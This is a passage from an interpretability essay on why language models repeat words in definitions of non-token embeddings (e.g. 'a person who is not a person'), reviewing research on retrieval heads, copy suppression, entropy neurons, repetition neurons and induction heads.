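Other heads retrieve information from the prompt, and researchers usually test them by hiding one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asking the model about it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, identifies a small set of these retrieval heads. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), the method counts a head as retrieving a token when the model outputs that token and the head's strongest attention is on the same token in the prompt. The head's score is the overlap between the tokens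 it retrieves and the hidden sentence.

Some methods for saving memory on long prompts remove retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why models then get facts wrong: they fail to find them, even though the facts are still in the text. A definition could fail in the same way if the head that should fetch the condition never attends to the right position. Chat models use the same retrieval heads as the base models they came from, so findings about these heads in chat models may carry over to the base models in Watkins's survey.

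### A signal that the answer is missing

Schulz treats missing information as the absence of a signal, but a model may represent it with a signal of its own. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) analyses how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is made up or obscure, and the model apologised that it could find no record of him.

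The model's "can't answer" features were active by default, because the format of a chat between a human and an assistant was enough to activate them. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default for any name, strengthened them. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed both groups, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

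The circuit is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that turning up the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and that the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

Models also learn to refuse during chat training, which the models in Watkins's survey didn't have. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, Claude continued with "Pickleball". But Ferrando and colleagues found their features in a base model, so base models may also carry some sign of unfamiliarity, even if they don't use it to refuse.

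If so, the absence of a known word would itself add a signal to the residual stream. Heads could copy this signal to the end of the prompt, where it might favour vague definitions. Measuring the length and direction of the heads' outputs could distinguish the two possibilities. If the heads write almost nothing, their outputs should be short for every non-token embedding. If they carry a signal of unfamiliarity, their outputs should have a normal length and point in much the same direction whichever random vector is in the prompt.

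### A random vector is not an empty slot

The defined word's position may also never be empty, because earlier heads can add information to it from "A typical definition of" and the MLPs process its vector like any other.

The MLPs can probably get only a weak signal from the random vector. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.016 to any given pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Each MLP in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons, and if their patterns were unrelated to one another, the best match would still be only about 0.06. A real word can match some neurons much more closely, because training shaped its embedding and the neurons together. The random vector has many weak matches and no strong one, but these may be enough to nudge the definition towards music or periods of time.

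When the vector is very far from the centroid, it is much longer than anything the layers add to it. If it has length 10,000 and they add a vector of length 50 at right angles to it, its direction changes by only about 0.3 degrees. After layer normalisation, heads in every layer therefore receive almost the same vector from that position. It contains no facts, but its value vector can still be long, so a head that attends to it can add a large vector to the residual stream.

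Watkins's outputs also suggest that the position carries some information, since different random vectors lead to different definitions. Greedy decoding could exaggerate this variety when words are nearly tied, because a tiny difference in score then produces a different word, but some information about the vector must still reach the output.

The empty-string prompt produced no contradictions, which suggests that "a thing that is not a thing" may depend on something the random vector contributes. The evidence is thin, because contradictions are uncommon with random vectors too, and a single greedy output from each model could easily have missed them.

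### Glitch tokens

Some tokens are in the vocabulary but rarely appear in the model's training data, which places them between real words and random vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins came across them in January 2023 while clustering the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. The same odd strings kept appearing closest to the clusters' centres, and many were also unusually close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. Several seem to come from Reddit usernames, web-shop code and computer games. They were probably common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the models.

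Models struggled even to repeat these glitch tokens. When asked to repeat 'rawdownload' in quotation marks, ChatGPT answered "LL". Without the quotation marks, it repeated the word correctly, because the tokenizer then split the word and the space before it into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download". OpenAI later fixed the problem in ChatGPT.

GPT-3's output for these tokens ranged from real knowledge to apparent nonsense. It correctly linked " gmaxwell", apparently a Bitcoin developer's username, with Bitcoin. But it associated "attRot", a variable from the game Kerbal Space Program, with gods. In stories about " petertodd", it often replaced the name with " Leilan", another glitch token. A poorly learned token can therefore lead a model to produce specific but wrong content rather than silence or a stock phrase.

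Some of the strangeness came from the prompts. One reader told GPT-3 that a list of glitch tokens was a coded language and asked what the language's inventor would say about itself. With the list deleted, the model still answered, "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". As with the empty-string prompt, the rest of the prompt was enough to produce an answer.

Attention heads fail to copy a glitch token because its embedding is poor. But "person" in a definition is an ordinary word with a well-trained embedding, so heads can copy it normally no matter what token is being defined.

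## How recall normally overrides copying

The kind-word of a definition is always available to copy, so the fallback hypothesis must explain what usually stops the model from repeating it. In the comment below *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, Schulz wrote that simple patterns such as word repetition are "normally overwritten". Each part of the model only adds to the residual stream, so nothing in it is literally overwritten. The nearest equivalent is that a stored fact adds more to the score of the right word than copying adds to the score of the repeated one.

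Here is a simple version of that contest at the end of "A typical definition of 'civilian' would be 'a person who is not a". The numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out all other words.

| Contribution to the logit | "soldier" | "person" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence frame | 2 | 2 |
| Recall of what "civilian" means | 6 | 0 |
| Copying from the prompt | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

"Soldier" leads by 3 logits, which makes it about 20 times as probable as "person". If a non-token embedding replaces "civilian" and recall contributes nothing, "soldier" falls to 2 while "person" stays at 5, which reverses the ratio. Copying adds the same 3 in both cases. Even if recall still contributes 2 instead of 6, "person" leads by 1, so a vector that gives the model only weak information about a word could lead to the same output as a vector that gives it none.

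The sum assumes that recall is stronger than copying when both are present, and that only the higher score of "soldier" keeps the model from writing "person". Experiments show that which of the two is stronger depends heavily on the prompt, and that GPT-2-small, one of the models that produced "a person who is not a person", has attention heads that directly lower the score of a copied word.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

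*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) set recall against copying with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where recall favours "Apple" and copying favours "Google". Across 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2-small gave the copied word a higher probability than the true one 96% of the time. Pythia 6.9b favoured the true word more often, but still only in about 30% of cases.

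On these prompts, copying overrides recall, and GPT-2-small copies the false word even when it has the fact. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that each model completes correctly, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2-small ranked the right answer first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. They rebuilt the set with only facts the model does complete correctly, and the true word still won in only 5% of 6,098 prompts.

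The prompt strongly favours copying, though, because it repeats a whole sentence up to the last word, which gives induction a long match. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated half with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", the true word won in just under 50% of cases. Changing the word at the start had a much smaller effect, with the true word winning in 1.9% of cases with "Review" and 6.4% with "Assess".

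A definition gives copying a weaker cue than either of these formats, since only "a" comes before both the kind-word and the blank. The cue was weaker still in the experiment by Niu and colleagues, where a stray word in front of a question stayed far less probable than the right answer. That result comes from a different model, but the rough order makes sense. Recall is much stronger than copying when the cue is a stray word, about equal when a false statement precedes a question, and weaker when a sentence is repeated word for word. "Civilian" should be closer to the stray-word case. However, "person" fits the slot, which a stray word usually doesn't, and nobody appears to have tested this case.

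Irrelevant text can also override recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues put unrelated passages before questions that six models could answer. In over 60% of cases, the models did not give the answer they had learned. Niu's results differ, perhaps because a passage is much longer than a stray word.

Some of the correct answers in the iPhone experiment may have come from copying rather than recall. More than half of the GPT-2-small prompts were about cars or computers, and many of the product names begin with the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007" or "Honda Aviator", so a model can copy the answer from the name. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject, an intervention that put the true word ahead for cars and computers left the copied word ahead in nearly every other category. The definition prompt avoids this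 problem because "civilian" doesn't contain "soldier".

### Heads that push the copied word down

Ortu and colleagues also found that two heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero), supplied about 70% of all the attention heads' support for the true word in GPT-2-small. These heads mainly attend to "Google" and lower its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the score of "Apple", as one would expect. Removing both heads reduced the share of cases in which the true word won from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised it to about 50%.

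Making "Google" less likely produces "Apple" only if "Apple" is the next most likely word, as it usually was in the repeated-sentence prompts. In the question format, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the same fivefold boost cut the number of copied answers from 2,171 to 175 but raised the number of true answers by only about 600. About 1,400 prompts ended with a word that was neither. These heads evidently suppress copying, whether or not the true answer replaces the copied word.

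McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already worked out what L10H7 does in ordinary text. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", and the process has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 picks up this prediction at the final position and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the right answer, "war".

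They checked the last two steps in the head's weights. When they gave the head a query representing the prediction of a word, it attended most to that same word for 95.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary. When the head attended only to one word, that word was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most in 84.7% of cases.

To find out how much of the head's work this explains, they stripped it down. The reduced head could respond only to the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the score of each word it attended to. They then compared the model's output probabilities with the originals, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions (KL divergence):

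$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced head}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect on a large sample of web text. This means that if removing the direct effect shifts the output by 100 units, the reduced head shifts it by about 23. That is unusually complete for an account of a single head, but the figure depends on the measure. On a measure that counts how much each prediction's error changed in either direction, the reduced head preserved only 45% of the effect.

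This is a problem for the fallback hypothesis, because L10H7 can lower "Google" without any knowledge about iPhones, as long as the model is predicting "Google" and there is an earlier "Google" to attend to. Much of what looked like recall overriding copying in GPT-2-small is therefore a general suppression of repetition, which should also occur on a prompt with no fact to recall.

### Repetition when the brake fails

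GPT-2-small has an attention head that suppresses copying, but it still completed a definition with "a person who is not a person". The head can very probably suppress "person", because the words it can't suppress are mostly function words such as "a", "of" and "that", and rarely nouns. So in that output, suppression either failed or was too weak to prevent the repetition. The fallback hypothesis doesn't include either possibility.

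There is no obvious reason why suppression should fail when a fact is missing. L10H7 responds to the prediction of "person" at the final position, so it should attend more to the word when earlier layers predict it more strongly. If anything, suppression should be stronger when "soldier" is no longer a competing prediction.

Suppression could still fail in at least two ways. First, heads in the same layer run in parallel, so L10H7 can't respond to copying that happens in its own layer or later. Two of the heads that Ortu and colleagues found promoting the copied word, L10H0 and L10H10, are in that layer, which leaves only L11H10 to counteract them. Second, a suppression head's attention weights must sum to one, so if the random vector draws half of the weight, only half is left for "person", and the score of "person" falls by half as much. Both explanations are speculation, but they lead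 to different predictions. The first problem should also occur with ordinary words, while the second requires an unusual vector in the prompt.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether suppression is at work. An experimenter would find vectors that make GPT-2-small repeat "person", remove L10H7 and L11H10, and measure how much the logit of "person" rises. If it rises as much as it does with "civilian", the heads were suppressing the repeated word, but the copying was too strong for them. If it hardly changes, the heads weren't suppressing the word even before they were removed.

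Such experiments need careful interpretation because the amount of suppression depends on the amount of copying. McDougall and colleagues showed this with sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to somebody. GPT-2-small correctly predicts "John". Three heads copy the name, and the suppression heads make it less likely, but not by enough to change the answer. When the three copying heads were removed, later heads made up for part of the loss. The suppression heads L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less to suppress. Removing a copying head on a definition prompt would likewise understate that head's contribution. Blocking all attention to "person" has a different drawback, since it affects both the heads that copy the word and the heads that suppress it.

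It is also unclear how far this applies beyond GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia, but they don't explain when the head acts or how strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that clearly favoured the copied word and no concentrated opposition to it. Switching off that head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised the true word's win rate only from 15% to 22%. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that heads favouring the prompt and heads favouring stored knowledge can trade roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly, so a head that suppresses "Google" after "Redefine" may do something else in a definition.

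Some models may choose between recall and copying with something closer to a single control than a sum of competing signals. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) summarises work by Minder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to choose between the prompt and prior knowledge. They found a single direction in one layer that controls how much the model relies on the prompt. If the base models in Watkins's survey have such a direction, a random vector might shift them along it towards copying. That would be a third route to repetition, and again it wouldn't depend on a head failing to retrieve the fact.

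### Neurons that reduce confidence

Besides suppression heads, GPT-2-small has entropy neurons, which make it less confident in a repetition. They are named after the measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains that these last-layer neurons write large vectors to the residual stream, in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. The vectors still increase the stream's magnitude, so the final layer normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and all the logits move closer together.

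In the sum for "civilian", halving every logit would lower "soldier" from 8 to 4 and "person" from 5 to 2.5. "Soldier" would still come first, but it would be about 4.5 times as probable as "person" instead of about 20 times.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2-small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model became very confident during the repeat, and several entropy neurons became more active. When the researchers held the most important one at its average level from the first half, the entropy of the predictions dropped by up to 70%. The neuron also became much less active when they disabled one of the model's induction heads, so it seems to respond to copying.

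Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) go further in *Context Copying Modulation*, concluding that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in a range of models. Disabling these neurons changed the generated text significantly, which is harder to explain if they mostly preserve the order of the candidate words. Perhaps the order changes mainly when two words are nearly tied, and one early change can alter the rest of a long text. In a single greedy choice between "person" and "member", a failure of these neurons is less likely to cause the repetition than a failure of the suppression heads, because losing the neurons would mostly change the margin between the two words rather than which one ranks first.

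### What else could win once recall is gone

Even if recall contributes nothing and suppression fails, the copied word must still outscore every other candidate, including words that are simply common. In Pythia 410m, Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident the model is, the closer its predictions come to the word frequencies in its training text. They also found neurons that help control this by raising or lowering each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. As a hypothetical example, if such a neuron added half the natural logarithm of each word's frequency, a word ten times as common as another would gain about 1.15 logits on it, multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by about 3.2.

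The neuron they examined most closely makes common words less likely. Pythia 410m tends to predict these words more often than they occur, so lowering their probability brings its output closer to the true frequencies. A model that has lost the defined word may therefore favour common nouns even without a special neuron promoting them.

"Person" and "thing" are both common nouns, so frequency could account for part of their success. But frequency can't explain why the two halves of the definition match. A preference for common words would produce the same few nouns whatever the kind-word was, whereas the models wrote "a piece of music that is not a piece of music" and "a period of time that is not a period of time", which look like copying.

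A stronger competitor is the answer typical of the question. Chughtai and colleagues describe recall as a sum in which no single part has to be enough on its own, and illustrate it with a made-up model that recognises multiples of six. The model adds 1 if a number is even, adds 1 if it is a multiple of three, and always subtracts 1.5. Twelve scores 0.5 and passes, while eight scores −0.5 and fails. Without the part that checks for multiples of three, twelve would also score −0.5, though the part that checks for even numbers would still add 1.

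Something similar should happen to a factual prompt without its subject. In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that respond to the words "has the capital city" raised some cities more than others, and the preferred cities were much the same whichever country the prompt named. With the subject's contribution gone, these preferences remain, and greedy decoding has a favourite to pick. (Preliminary results suggest that the subject has more influence on such heads in larger models.)

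"A member of" looks like this kind of answer. It is the most common theme in Watkins's survey, and the first "member" in a definition can't be a copy because the word isn't in the prompt. *Mapping the semantic void III* reports that at distances of 0.5 and 1 from the centroid, the vast majority of GPT-J's definitions were "a person who is a member of a group" or a variant of it.

The centroid is an even better test because the average of all embeddings contains nothing that distinguishes one word from another. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* reports that GPT-2-small, GPT-2-xl, GPT-J, Pythia 160m and Pythia 12b all defined it as a person who is or isn't a member of something. Pythia 2.8b defined it as "a thing that is not a thing". Given the empty string, the same model began with "a person who is not a" and continued with "member". This fits the pattern in Pythia 1b's outputs, where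 "person" leads to a stock phrase and "thing" leads to a repeat.

A model can also give a typical answer first and then copy from it. GPT-2-small's definition of the centroid began "a person who is a member of a group of people", then described those people as members of a group of people, and so on until Watkins's listing breaks off. The first "member of a group" was a stock phrase, and once it was in the text, the model could keep copying it.

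These forces might combine as follows, again with invented numbers. In a prompt with a non-token embedding, the 3 that copying gave "person" is the sum of 5 from the heads that copy and −2 from the heads that suppress. The word "member" gets 4 for being a typical answer.

| Contribution to the logit | "member" | "person" | "person" without suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence frame | 2 | 2 | 2 |
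| Typical answer | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads that copy | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copy suppression | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 7 |

With suppression working, "member" is about 2.7 times as probable as "person", and without it the ratio reverses. The fact is missing in both cases, so its absence can't be what decides between the two endings. On these numbers, Schulz's mechanism explains why "soldier" drops out, but not why "person" sometimes beats "member". "Thing" wins even with suppression working if no stock phrase gives a rival those 4 points.

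### Whether the model takes "not" into account

The repeated word makes the definition contradictory only because of "not", so perhaps "not" has little effect on the models. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, found that mentioning something to rule it out can make a model more likely to say it. GPT-2 correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answers "Chicago" when the prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago".

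They tested this with about 22,000 factual prompts, each paired with a wrong answer. Before each prompt, they put a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam", repeated up to five times. Adding one such sentence considerably increased the share of prompts for which the wrong answer was more probable than the right one, and adding more increased it further. This happened in GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B. A version of Gemma trained to follow instructions was somewhat sensitive to the word "not", but Watkins's survey included no models with this kind of training.

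A related word in the prompt also led the model to the wrong answer, for example "France" when the wrong answer was "French", so copying doesn't explain the whole effect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that words in the prompt cue the model to retrieve associated words from memory, regardless of what the surrounding sentence means.

In all of these prompts, though, "not" is in an earlier sentence and the sentence to be completed is affirmative, whereas in the definition "not" applies directly to the blank. Ignoring "not" also wouldn't explain why a model would choose "person", because the model would then be completing "a person who is a", where repeating "person" is no longer contradictory but is still pointless.

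Watkins's outputs suggest that "not" has little to do with the repetition. Very close to the centroid, OpenLLaMa 3b got stuck repeating "is a person who is a person who", which contains no negation. "Member" follows "a person who is a" just as readily as "a person who is not a". A direct test would be to compare the lead of "person" over "member" with and without "not" in the prompt. If the lead is about the same, the contradiction arises only because the sentence frame happened to contain "not".

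The same test is worth running on "civilian" to check whether a model has recalled the definition. "Soldier" correctly completes "a person who is not a" but not "a person who is a". If a model scores "soldier" equally high in both, it is producing a word associated with civilians, and it would seem to have recalled the definition only because the correct answer happens to be a strong association.

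## Whether models repeat more when they know less

If copying takes over when recall fails, a model should repeat itself more often on questions it can't answer. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) looked for this in models' outputs instead of inside the network. They treat three faults as fallbacks for missing knowledge. A model may repeat earlier text word for word, write degenerate text (repeating one pattern with small changes), or hallucinate (invent plausible facts). In their experiments, small models that ran out of facts mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones more often invented facts.

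### Lists with too few answers

Most of the experiments used 95 questions that have a short list of well-known answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Each prompt called for 25 answers, although no question had more than 15, so even a model that recalled everything would run out of correct answers. Ivgi and colleagues used greedy decoding and scored an answer as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared, and as a repetition every time after that.

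One prompt began "The following 25 planets are in our solar system". The model listed the eight planets and then added Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which count as hallucinations. It filled the remaining twelve places by repeating its four most recent answers in changing order, and returned to Mercury only when it started the whole list again.

Pythia 12b almost always gave correct answers first, then hallucinations, then repetitions. Every combination of model and question set in the paper's statistical test followed this order far more closely than expected by chance. Some of the order is unavoidable, because an answer can't be a repeat until it has appeared once, and the correct answers eventually run out. But a model doesn't have to hallucinate before it repeats itself, and Pythia 12b could have started repeating right after Neptune.

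In another test, Ivgi and colleagues replaced real names with invented ones, as in "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", so no correct answer existed. Hallucinations made up about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones, while the larger models repeated themselves less. The models never declined to answer. They were base models and had not been trained to refuse, unlike Claude, which has a "can't answer" default.

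Longer training reduced repetition, as greater size did. Pythia 6.9b mostly repeated facts after 2 to 4 billion tokens, and it repeated fewer as training went on. Aoyama and colleagues estimate that Pythia's induction heads form earlier, so at that stage the model could probably copy well but had learned few facts.

A prompt that announces 25 items pushes a model to keep writing, but the trend also appeared when the prompt gave no number. As the Pythia models grew, the average number of repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The researchers also showed the base models three example lists that ended once every answer had been given, such as a list of the two moons of Mars. This made Pythia only slightly more likely to stop.

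Raising the temperature reduced Pythia 12b's repetitions but increased its hallucinations and led to fewer correct answers. If a correct answer has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at temperature 1 chooses another answer almost half the time. Sampling definitions at temperature 1, as Scherlis suggested, would probably replace some of the contradictions with invented meanings.

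In Watkins's experiment, "a person who is a member of a group" is closer to a hallucination, and "a thing that is not a thing" is closer to a repetition. If the trend carries over to definitions, contradictory ones should become rarer as models grow. The results of Kukreja and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a random word in the prompt gained more in larger models. Watkins published the outputs of seven sizes of Pythia, so counting the contradictions in them could show which trend is stronger in definitions.

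Lists also make repetition unusually easy, because every line starts with a number, which gives induction a regular pattern to follow, and any earlier answer is the right kind of word for the next line. The most useful test of the fallback hypothesis would give the same model the same question with a real name and with an invented one, so that only the missing knowledge differs. Ivgi and colleagues instead mainly compare the mix of faults across models.

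Models also repeat words when they have the fact, as they did with the iPhone prompts. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze gave an earlier example in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019). They asked models such as BERT to fill in a blank in a sentence that followed a misleading word, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". These "misprimes" easily distracted the models, which could answer "talk" instead of "fly".

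### Loops that start with high confidence

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arise after ordinary text with loops that the prompt induces. They gave Pythia 1.4b the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. On a smaller sample of 1,000 sentences, Pythia 70m looped in 98.9% of cases and Pythia 6.9b in 83.1%.

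To induce the same loops, the researchers prompted the model with only two copies of each sequence it had repeated. The model always continued with further copies. This gave them pairs of prompts with identical output, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop began.

When a loop arose after ordinary text, the model gave its words high probabilities from the first cycle. In the induced loops, the probabilities started low and rose steeply around the second repetition. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, so the words of a natural loop were bound to be fairly likely after the original text. The induced loops start from the same sequence with no text before it, which would make almost any sentence harder to predict.

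The two kinds of loop also seemed to involve different attention heads. Mahaut and Franzon trained a translation from each head's output to the model's final prediction, then measured how strongly the head favoured the token that continues the loop over the most likely token that would break it. In natural loops, most heads favoured the loop to some degree and none clearly opposed it. In induced loops, most heads had almost no effect, a few favoured the loop strongly, and a growing number opposed it.

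Two heads, L4H4 and L9H9, favoured the loop in both conditions. In natural loops, they became strongly active only at the second cycle, when the text already contained two copies of the sequence. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts differently, then sets off the same copying that the induced prompts trigger from the start. The timing fits this explanation well, but a trained translation can find information in a head's output that the model doesn't use. Switching the heads off would be a firmer test of what they do.

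Replacing greedy decoding with top-p sampling, which picks at random from the most probable words, also affected the loops differently. With a low threshold, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, but after ordinary text the model often looped on different words. Induced loops were more stable, and once the prompt contained several copies, the model kept repeating the same words even when sampling from a wide range of candidates.

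These results count against one simple version of the fallback idea, that a model repeats itself because it has no clear preference for the next word. When the natural loops began, the model did have a clear preference. The loops also followed ordinary sentence openings that weren't chosen to call for a missing fact, so loops can evidently occur without a prompt that the model can't answer.

The results don't count against Schulz's version, because confidence in the next word is different from knowledge of the fact. In the invented sum for "civilian", "soldier" led "person" by 3 logits with recall, and "person" led by 3 without it. If these were the only two possible words, the model would be about 95% confident in the leading word in both cases, although it has the fact in only one. Ivgi and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that once a model is using a fallback, the fallback itself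 may give certain tokens high scores.

Low confidence doesn't have to mean missing knowledge, since several answers may be right, as with the colours of apples. To test whether missing knowledge causes repetition, an experimenter has to vary the knowledge itself, as in the comparison between "civilian" and a non-token embedding, instead of using the output's confidence as a proxy.

### The first repeat and the later ones

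Much of the research on loops studies why they continue, but "A thing that is not a thing" ends after one repeat, so we need to explain how repetition starts.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how a sentence's probability changes as copies of it pile up. They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and compared probabilities such as

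$$P(\text{oranges} \mid \text{I love}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{oranges} \mid \text{I love oranges. I love})$$

After one copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the original sentence, whether the sentence came from a book, came from Wikipedia or was a string of random tokens. With further copies, the probabilities rose almost steadily until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It doesn't match human writing well, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in the training text repeated the one before.

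When repeated, sentences that started out likely rose in probability faster than random strings and reached higher probabilities. Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops because it tends to write likely sentences. Xu and colleagues therefore explain a loop as starting when the model writes a likely sentence, whose presence in the text makes it even more likely. Their explanation doesn't involve missing knowledge, but they didn't compare prompts that the model could and couldn't answer, so their experiments don't rule it out as a further cause.

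They also found a way to train the effect away. Their method, DITTO, gives the model artificial text in which one sentence repeats many times. If $p_n$ is a word's probability in copy $n$, the training minimises

$$-\log\left(1 - \left|\,p_n - \lambda\,p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

which is smallest when $p_n = \lambda\,p_{n-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a word with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next. The trained model repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. This training contains no new facts, so a model can stop looping without learning anything that it was missing.

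Self-reinforcement explains some of Watkins's stranger outputs, such as "is a person who is a person who is a person who" from OpenLLaMa 3b. But like induction, it explains the later words of a copied phrase better than the first.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes how attention changes during a loop. Models normally attend most to the sink at the start of the text and to the latest tokens. When the latest tokens are all copies of one sequence, attention to them rises further, which makes the next copy more likely. This process, too, starts only after repetition has begun.

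*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that recent models with up to 31 billion parameters still get stuck in loops. A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. At a high setting, the penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A penalty would probably also stop "a person who is not a person", but this would reveal nothing about the cause, because the penalty suppresses repetition whatever causes it.

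### Neurons that respond to repetition

MLP neurons are also involved in repetition loops. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and marked where the repeated sequence began for the second time. They then compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before and after that point. The neurons with the largest increases were mostly in the last layer, with a smaller group around the middle of the network. Their activity kept growing as the repetition continued.

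Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the loop removed the repetition from up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition. When they increased the neurons' activity in texts without loops, repetition became more common. In one case, Gemma-2B finished a sentence about kitchen sinks and then started copying what it had written before the intervention. Increasing activity in randomly chosen neurons also produced many loops, though fewer, so some of the effect may come from simply disturbing the model.

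The method selects neurons whose activity rises once a loop has begun, so it is likely to find neurons that keep the loop going. A neuron that helped produce the first repeat and then became inactive would not score highly. To look for such neurons in definitions, an experimenter could compare neuron activity at the final "a" when the model is about to write "thing" with activity at the same point when it is about to write something else.

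A related method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features instead of single neurons. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports that activating "repetition features" increased repetition more in GPT-2-small than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2-small, features in layer 9 had a larger effect than those in layer 11. This may be relevant to "a person who is not a person", which the same model produced, because the layer 10 head L10H7 can suppress a repeated word only if earlier layers already predict it.

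It is not fully clear how repetition neurons and induction heads are related. Hiraoka and Inui found the two concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but saw no strong match in Pythia or LLaMA. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested both with ablations in Llama-3.1-8B. The model was given ten letter sequences labelled "Foo" or "Bar", and then had to classify a new sequence, such as "XHXH", by whether it had a pattern.

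Removing repetition neurons in the late layers cut the model's recognition of patterned sequences by up to 60%. Removing three or more induction heads cut it by about 75% on the letter tasks. Either removal could also improve results on sequences without a pattern, so the model may partly have shifted towards the "no pattern" label. Removing both groups almost eliminated its ability to recognise patterns.

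Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the neurons that enforce it. Ablating the heads and ablating the neurons had similar effects, which fits this proposal but would also fit two separate mechanisms that both contribute to the task. A more direct test would be to remove the heads and check whether the neurons become less active. Removing the middle-layer neurons may be more useful in practice, since it reduced repetition while mostly preserving the model's ability to learn from examples.

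Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim about induction heads in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They argued that induction heads dominate the logits during repetition and effectively prevent other heads from influencing the output. They called this dominance "toxicity" and proposed a training method to limit it. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined". The claim doesn't fit well with the natural loops that Mahaut and Franzon studied, because many heads contributed to them. It fits the induced loops somewhat better, although several heads opposed the repetition there rather than having no effect.

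### The training text or the trained network?

Researchers also disagree about whether the tendency to loop comes from repetitive training text or from the trained network's copying heads and repetition features. To test the first explanation, Li and colleagues sorted text by how repetitive it was and trained GPT-2 on the different portions in 2023. Models with more repetitive training text produced more repetitive output, and blocking attention to repeated words during training reduced the effect.

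Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads need repeated pairs in the training text. The text can therefore cause repetition by shaping the network, so the text and the network are not really competing explanations. Researchers still disagree about whether the text determines the outcome or whether two models trained on the same text can turn out differently.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models with a very simple procedure. It starts from two random tokens, always adds the most probable next token, and lets the model see only the last two:

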